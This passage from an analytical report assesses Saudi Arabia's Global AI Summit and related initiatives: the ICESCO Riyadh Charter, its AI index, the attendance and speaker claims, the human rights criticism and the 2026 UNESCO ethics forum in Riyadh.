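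ICESCO warns that the Islamic world is projected to receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. Elsewhere in the document, it gives 2% as the region's expected contribution to the global AI market and treats the estimate as out of date.

### From the launch to the index

ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, announced the charter at the summit on 11 September 2024. He also described a proposed AI monitoring committee, a consortium to help states build digital infrastructure, and a plan with SDAIA to train 25,000 young people in AI. The training plan is separate from Elevate, the Google Cloud programme for women, which has the same target. ICESCO's announcement included no deadline for the training. It is unconfirmed whether the committee exists, and its planned role was to follow progress in AI and advise policymakers, not to check whether governments obey the charter.

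Six months later, all 53 ICESCO member states approved the charter at an Executive Council session in Tunisia, as Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* reported on 2 March 2025. This gives it much broader formal support than the Call for Action has. But the council's 2022 decision also required approval by ICESCO's General Conference, which is unconfirmed. Approval by ICESCO's governing bodies would not make the charter part of national law.

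On 15 December 2025, AlMalik and SDAIA president Abdullah Alghamdi signed an agreement to "adopt and implement" the charter. ICESCO (2025) announced joint initiatives, training and a common framework for AI governance, but no budget or timetable. The agreement added no new party, since ICESCO and SDAIA had launched the charter together.

The seven principles that ICESCO listed for that agreement concern fairness, privacy, safety, openness about how systems work, responsibility for their results, humane values, and benefits to society and the environment. They match the headings of SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles for Saudi Arabia. Although the agreement is meant to carry out the charter, the list leaves out the ideas that set the charter apart, which are "truth and authenticity", solidarity and the personal virtues. ICESCO may have meant the list as a supplement, since it spoke of principles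 "strengthening" the charter. If not, the agreement would spread Saudi policy more than ICESCO's. The best place to compare the wording is the nine-page journal reprint of the charter, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

A week before that signing, ICESCO launched its AI Index for the Islamic World in Baku. ICESCO (2025) dates the launch to Monday 8 December, while Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* gives Tuesday, perhaps because the conference was scheduled for two days. The index is supposed to measure trends in AI development and countries' readiness for AI. It covers nine countries so far, about a sixth of ICESCO's membership. AlMalik described it as part of the effort to implement the charter, and SDAIA's spokesman, Majid Al-Shehri, said it would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators.

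ICESCO's announcement does not include the indicators or any scores, so it is hard to tell whether the index measures ethics at all. A country could be ready for AI, with plenty of data centres and engineers, and still use it to discriminate. To test the charter, the index would need indicators such as whether people harmed by an AI system can obtain compensation.

The conference ended with a Baku Declaration, which *Baku Hosts Launch of the AI Index for the Islamic World* summarises. The declaration welcomes the index and acknowledges the risks of abuse and inequality. Its practical part is permissive, saying that member states "will be able to" develop national strategies with ethical safeguards, which they could already do. Azerbaijan described its national AI strategy for 2025–2028 at the conference, but did not present it as a result of the charter. ICESCO's announcements of the index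 and the December agreement also name no state that has changed a law or policy because of the charter.

### Comparison with UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and ICESCO says its charter continues that work. Almost all ICESCO members also belong to UNESCO, so they already had commitments on AI ethics before the charter. Neither text is a treaty, but they differ on three points that matter for judging the charter.

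UNESCO starts from international human rights law, whereas ICESCO starts from the values of the Islamic world. They overlap, since UNESCO also asks for respect for cultural diversity and ICESCO also defends human dignity. But a citizen with a complaint can appeal to a large body of treaties and court decisions on human rights, while no equivalent exists for "wisdom" or "solidarity".

UNESCO's recommendation also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. ICESCO's account of the charter has no comparable prohibition, although the principles of precaution and human control could support one. The omission matters because governments are often the ones using AI for surveillance.

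UNESCO asks its members to report on what they have done and publishes assessments of individual countries. ICESCO's index could eventually serve a similar purpose, but ICESCO would need to cover far more countries and publish its method.

Independent scholarship on the charter is scarce, and the main public defence comes from its sponsor. AlMalik presented it in Doha in May 2025 to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of Islamic jurists. According to ICESCO (2025), senior scholars praised it and called for the academy to include it in its recommendations and circulate it to all 57 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. AlMalik was a member of the academy, the rapporteur of the session and the chairman of the committee drafting its decisions, so this was not an independent review, though the scholars' praise may well have been sincere. The journal reprint's claim that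 Islamic scholars have "widely" endorsed the charter is not independent either, since the journal credits the reprint to ICESCO and SDAIA.

### Agreements with the World Bank, the ITU and UNESCO

SDAIA has also made agreements with larger international bodies around the summit. At the first edition in 2020, it formed a partnership with the World Bank and signed an MoU with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. An MoU with a UN agency has the same limits as one with a company. How much money the two agreements involved, and whether they produced anything, is unconfirmed.

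In 2022 Saudi Arabia joined the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, a fund through which donors support digital projects in developing countries. This may be a firmer commitment, since partners in such a fund normally contribute money, but the size of the Saudi contribution is unconfirmed. Even if the amount were known, crediting Saudi Arabia with a particular project would be difficult because the World Bank pools the donors' money. The fund's annual reports are the natural place to look for the amount and for any projects linked to it.

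The results of the 2024 summit's initiative with UNESCO are also unconfirmed, but there is better evidence of Saudi Arabia's wider relationship with the organisation. UNESCO has assessed the country's readiness for AI, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence* relayed a Saudi Press Agency account of a very favourable report. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued a joint statement at a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026).

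ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices but is not independent of SDAIA, the summit's host. ICESCO's 2024 document lists ICAIRE's director, Abdulrahman Habib, as SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer. When SDAIA and ICAIRE both appear as partners in an agreement, they should not count as separate endorsements.

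## How to judge the guest list and the diplomatic effect

SDAIA reported more than 15,000 participants in 2022 and more than 30,000 delegates in 2024, but neither figure is reliable enough to show that attendance doubled. *AI Global Summit concludes in Riyadh with over 10,000 participants* (2022), a Saudi Press Agency report in Saudi Gazette, puts the 2022 attendance at "about 10,000". SDAIA published its higher figure a day later, and neither SDAIA nor the agency explained how it had counted.

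Reported attendance in 2024 was higher than forecast in person and far lower online. Arab News' *Third edition of Global AI Summit launches in Riyadh* (2024) reported that more than 20,000 people were expected in person and 25 million online. Afterwards SDAIA reported 30,000 delegates and 3.7 million views of its live stream. The online audience was therefore at most about 15% of the forecast, and probably less, since one person can account for several views. SDAIA welcomed the 30,000 delegates "over three days", so it may have counted people once for each day they came. In that case the number of individual attendees could be much closer to 10,000.

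SDAIA also counted speakers from over 90 countries in 2022 and from 100 in 2024, but a country needs only one speaker to be counted. The number of visitors from abroad, with each person counted once, would be more informative, but SDAIA's closing releases do not include it.

### Who spoke

Organisers announce speakers in advance to attract an audience, and some of those speakers cancel. It is worth checking who actually appeared.

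Speakers at the 2020 online summit included Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to the UN secretary-general, Charles Yang of Huawei, and several Saudi officials and executives, according to Arab News. Whether any ITU official gave a speech is unconfirmed.

SDAIA's closing release for 2022 named four prominent speakers:

- Amin Nasser, the chief executive of Aramco;
- Junaid Bajwa, chief medical scientist at Microsoft Research;
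- Sebastian Thrun, chief executive of the aircraft company Kitty Hawk;
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning.

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) confirms that Schmidhuber gave an address on the first morning. He directs the university's AI initiative, so two of the four, Schmidhuber and Nasser, already worked in the kingdom.

The guest list for 2024 was grander, but there is less evidence that the guests came. SDAIA's *Global AI Summit (GAIN) announces headline speakers* (2024) listed the heads of Qualcomm, Accenture and the chip companies Cerebras and Groq, along with Marc Raibert, the founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics. None of them is confirmed to have spoken. Arab News' report on the opening day describes speeches by Saudi officials only, and ICESCO's director-general spoke on the second day. Aramco signed an MoU with Cerebras on the first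 day, which makes it more likely that Cerebras's chief executive was there, although the company could have sent someone else to sign.

Most of the 15 people on SDAIA's headline list were executives or investors. The others included Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, and Deepak Chopra, the wellness author. SDAIA's spokesman, Majid Al-Shehri, pointed to the number of leaders from the consulting industry. Consultants and chip companies have an obvious reason to visit a government that is spending heavily on AI. Their attendance is good evidence that they expect business in Saudi Arabia, but much weaker evidence that they support its policies.

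### Who was missing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which develop some of the most capable AI models, do not appear in SDAIA's announcement or in the longer list in Middle East AI News' *300 AI leaders to convene in Riyadh next week for GAIN 2024* (2024). The nearest equivalents were Martin Kon, president of the Canadian model developer Cohere, and speakers from Google, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

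The longer list has about 100 names, and SDAIA later counted more than 450 speakers, so an employee of one of the four labs may have spoken without being listed. But SDAIA would surely have advertised the head of OpenAI if he had agreed to come. Nvidia also seems to have sent a less senior person than it could have. Middle East AI News named its chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the figures featured at the LEAP technology fair that March. The Nvidia speaker listed for GAIN was Simon See, who heads its AI technology centre.

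Foreign ministers and other cabinet members are hard to find on the 2024 list too. Germany's entry was Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in the digital ministry, and Kenya's was Philip Thigo, a special envoy. Lord Sarfraz was a member of Britain's House of Lords. The 2022 summit did better because ministers from the DCO's member states met there to agree the Riyadh AI Call for Action. Oman's commerce minister also toured the exhibition and attended a session on skills.

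### What speakers said about risk

Press reports from the summits contain few specific remarks about the dangers of AI. In 2020 Esam Alwagait, the director of Saudi Arabia's National Information Center, said regulation had to be "very agile" so that it would not hold entrepreneurs back. He also warned against opening up while there were still problems with trustworthy and ethical AI. He described the trade-off sensibly, but Arab News did not report any rule he would adopt.

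SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, was more general when he opened the 2024 summit. He said, "Despite the challenges, I remain optimistic," and called for unity and collaboration. Few people would disagree with that, or with Al-Shehri's statement before the event that "we also cannot afford to get it wrong".

The sessions may have been more substantive than the coverage of them. The 2024 guest list included David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Accenture's head of responsible AI for the region. Transcripts or recordings of their sessions would be a better guide to the quality of the discussion than the opening speeches.

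### The case that the summit builds Saudi standing

Huawei, Nvidia and Microsoft were partners of the 2024 summit. In GZERO Media's *Saudi Arabia plays host to AI world*, Alexa Parks, who covers the Middle East for the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the presence of so many large technology companies "a real victory for Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions". She thought it showed how seriously the industry took the kingdom's goals. GZERO is an affiliate of Eurasia Group, so it was quoting a colleague, but Parks is still more detached than SDAIA.

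Participation is a fair measure of the attention the summit attracts, but a poor one of influence. Parks herself gave much of the credit to things other than the conference, such as new data centres and an authoritarian government that can make policy quickly and stick to long-term investments.

As a more demanding test, Parks was also watching for smart-city agreements at the summit between American companies and Alat, a Saudi state-backed technology company. Such agreements could signal an American effort to push Chinese suppliers out. Alat had formed a $200 million partnership with Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance equipment, for the kingdom's smart cities. A few months later Alat's chief executive said that it would divest from China if it had to choose between China and the United States. On the summit's opening day the Saudi communications minister highlighted partnerships between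 Aramco, Alat and the American company Qualcomm. Arab News did not connect them with smart cities, so the result of the test is unclear.

The important bargaining between Riyadh, Washington and Beijing probably happens outside the summit. According to GZERO, neither the American nor the Chinese government was officially attending in 2024. The summit lets companies from both countries meet Saudi buyers, but there is no sign that it changed Washington's terms for licensing chip exports to the kingdom.

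Favourable publicity is a more plausible benefit. *Global AI Summit showcases KSA AI strategy*, a sympathetic commentary in Middle East AI News, agreed that the 2022 edition was "a big public relations exercise" and judged it a successful one. Edelman, an American public relations firm, distributed SDAIA's closing release that year on behalf of a company representing SDAIA. The release refers readers to the US Department of Justice, which keeps the register of foreign governments' agents. AAP, an Australian news agency, republished the release with a disclaimer that it had not helped write it. Coverage of this kind does not show that foreign journalists were impressed.

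There is some evidence that Saudi Arabia has a larger role in AI diplomacy than it used to. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, it spoke for the Arab Group in June 2026 at a UN General Assembly dialogue with the co-chairs of an independent scientific panel on AI. It called for ethical rules that protect privacy and human rights and take account of cultural differences. But the chair of the Arab Group rotates among its members, so Saudi Arabia may simply have been taking its turn.

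### The human rights criticism

Human rights groups argue that technology conferences improve the image of a government that jails people for what they write online. Their main campaign concerned the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which met in Riyadh in December 2024, three months after GAIN.

Shortly before the forum, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that dozens of people were in prison in Saudi Arabia for peaceful online speech, many of them charged under a counterterrorism law. One prisoner was Manahel al-Otaibi, a 29-year-old fitness instructor. Amnesty International told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the authorities had jailed her for her clothes and for posts against the male guardianship system. Computer Weekly cited the case of another Saudi citizen, whose death sentence the authorities commuted to 30 years in prison in September 2024, the month of the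 third GAIN Summit.

Amnesty International (2024) delivered a petition with more than 100,000 signatures to Saudi embassies, asking for the release of several people detained for expressing their views online. Its secretary-general, Agnès Callamard, told the Saudi authorities to use the forum for real reforms and not "as part of an image-washing campaign", according to Amnesty International UK. In a joint statement on the Human Rights Watch website (2024), 21 organisations wrote that the forum must not become "a tool for legitimizing oppression".

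The same argument could apply to GAIN, which the same government hosts, but the campaigners focused on the UN event. On 6 September 2024, four days before GAIN opened in Riyadh, Amnesty International Ireland (2024) published an appeal by 40 organisations about the UN forum in December. They probably focused on the forum partly because human rights were among its official themes and the UN is supposed to uphold them, which made the choice of host look especially hypocritical. No comparable campaign against GAIN has come to light.

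The digital rights group SMEX has made a criticism more directly relevant to GAIN because it concerns SDAIA's own work. SMEX warned that governments known to abuse their surveillance powers are acquiring facial recognition and behaviour-prediction software, and it named SDAIA as the body bringing AI into Saudi government services.

Some of the summit's own announcements are a better starting point than the guest list for investigating whether GAIN helps the Saudi state monitor people. In 2022 the head of public security described plans for the interior ministry and SDAIA to develop algorithms for services to visitors at the mosques in Mecca and Medina. In 2024 SDAIA announced AI passport gates at Neom's airport with the same ministry. It also agreed to cooperate on IT and data management with the Commission for the Promotion of Virtue and the Prevention of Vice, the kingdom's religious police.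 None of this proves abuse, and airports in many countries have automatic gates.

### How organisers and participants replied

The UN team that organised the internet forum said it had heard the campaigners' concerns and had tried to ensure unimpeded access, according to Eco-Business' *Cradle of freedom?*. The team defended the ban on personal attacks in its code of conduct as a way to make room for "safe, collegial exchange". Bissan Fakih, Amnesty's campaigner on Saudi Arabia, objected that the rule prevented her from criticising the crown prince, because that would single someone out.

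Some critics took part anyway. Amnesty sent its first delegation to Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi activist who feared for her safety there addressed the forum remotely, according to Dawn's *Activist tells UN forum how Saudis ‘silence dissent’*. Their participation is probably the best answer to the charge of image-washing, since the forum also gave the government's opponents an audience in Riyadh.

SDAIA cannot easily give the same answer, because the UN forum is open to civil society, whereas SDAIA chooses GAIN's speakers. The published speaker lists for 2024 include no human rights organisation.

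### UNESCO's forum as a test of influence

If the summit had given Saudi Arabia real influence, other governments and organisations would have changed their policies because of it. UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which SDAIA hosted in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, is a useful place to look for such changes. The forum was originally meant to coincide with the fourth GAIN Summit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*. When SDAIA moved GAIN to 2027, the forum went ahead without it.

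The UNESCO forum was far smaller than GAIN but attracted more senior officials. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended. Before the event, the Saudi Press Agency had said in Al Riyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* that 194 countries would take part. UNESCO has 194 member states, so the agency may have been counting invitations.

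Speakers from international bodies were also more direct about risk than those quoted in the reports from GAIN. UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, spoke of growing concern about AI safety and control over AI's increasing capabilities. He also mentioned its effects on jobs and data centres' use of energy and water.

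On 15 September ministers met behind closed doors, and Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE then issued a joint statement. allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) summarises it. The statement calls for UNESCO to give its members more help with national AI strategies, for special attention to developing countries, particularly in Africa, and for narrower gaps in access to AI infrastructure. The summary mentions no deadline or budget.

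Three parties issued the statement, but Alghamdi led two of them, as SDAIA's president and chairman of ICAIRE's board. He and Regnér co-chaired the meeting. It is unconfirmed whether the other governments at the meeting endorsed the wording.

The statement relies on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, and the summary mentions neither the Riyadh Charter nor the Call for Action. Alghamdi said at the opening that countries should adapt common principles to their national priorities and cultures. The statement does refer to cultural diversity, but UNESCO's recommendation already did. On this evidence, Saudi Arabia is helping to promote UNESCO's principles, and little suggests that UNESCO has adopted Saudi ones.

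ICAIRE is the strongest link between GAIN and the forum. At the 2024 summit, SDAIA announced the agreement to open the centre under UNESCO's auspices, and two years later the centre was a partner in organising the forum. The centre is a lasting diplomatic result, but GAIN probably did not cause it, because UNESCO's governing bodies have to approve such centres first.

Saudi officials made larger claims. An ICAIRE adviser told Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, that hosting the forum confirmed the kingdom's position as an active partner in AI governance. The culture minister made a similar claim in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. *Global Forum on Ethics of AI to be held in Riyadh* (2026), a Saudi Press Agency article in Arab News, predicted that delegates would "recalibrate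 the global balance of power". Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* reported that the director-general, Khaled El-Enany, welcomed Saudi work on ethical AI, but thanking the host is normal courtesy. The forum had met in Slovenia and Thailand before Riyadh, and few people would say that hosting it made either country a leading power in AI.

### GAIN and the intergovernmental AI summits

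GAIN also differs from the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Those summits move between host countries, and governments sign the texts. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies made safety commitments. Dozens of countries signed declarations in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, although the United States and the UK refused to sign in Paris. GAIN has a permanent host and no state signatories of its own, and it produces mainly company agreements and texts that belong to other organisations. Alghamdi attended the Seoul summit, and Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024) listed preparations for GAIN among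 that summit's subjects, but he more likely discussed them on the sidelines.
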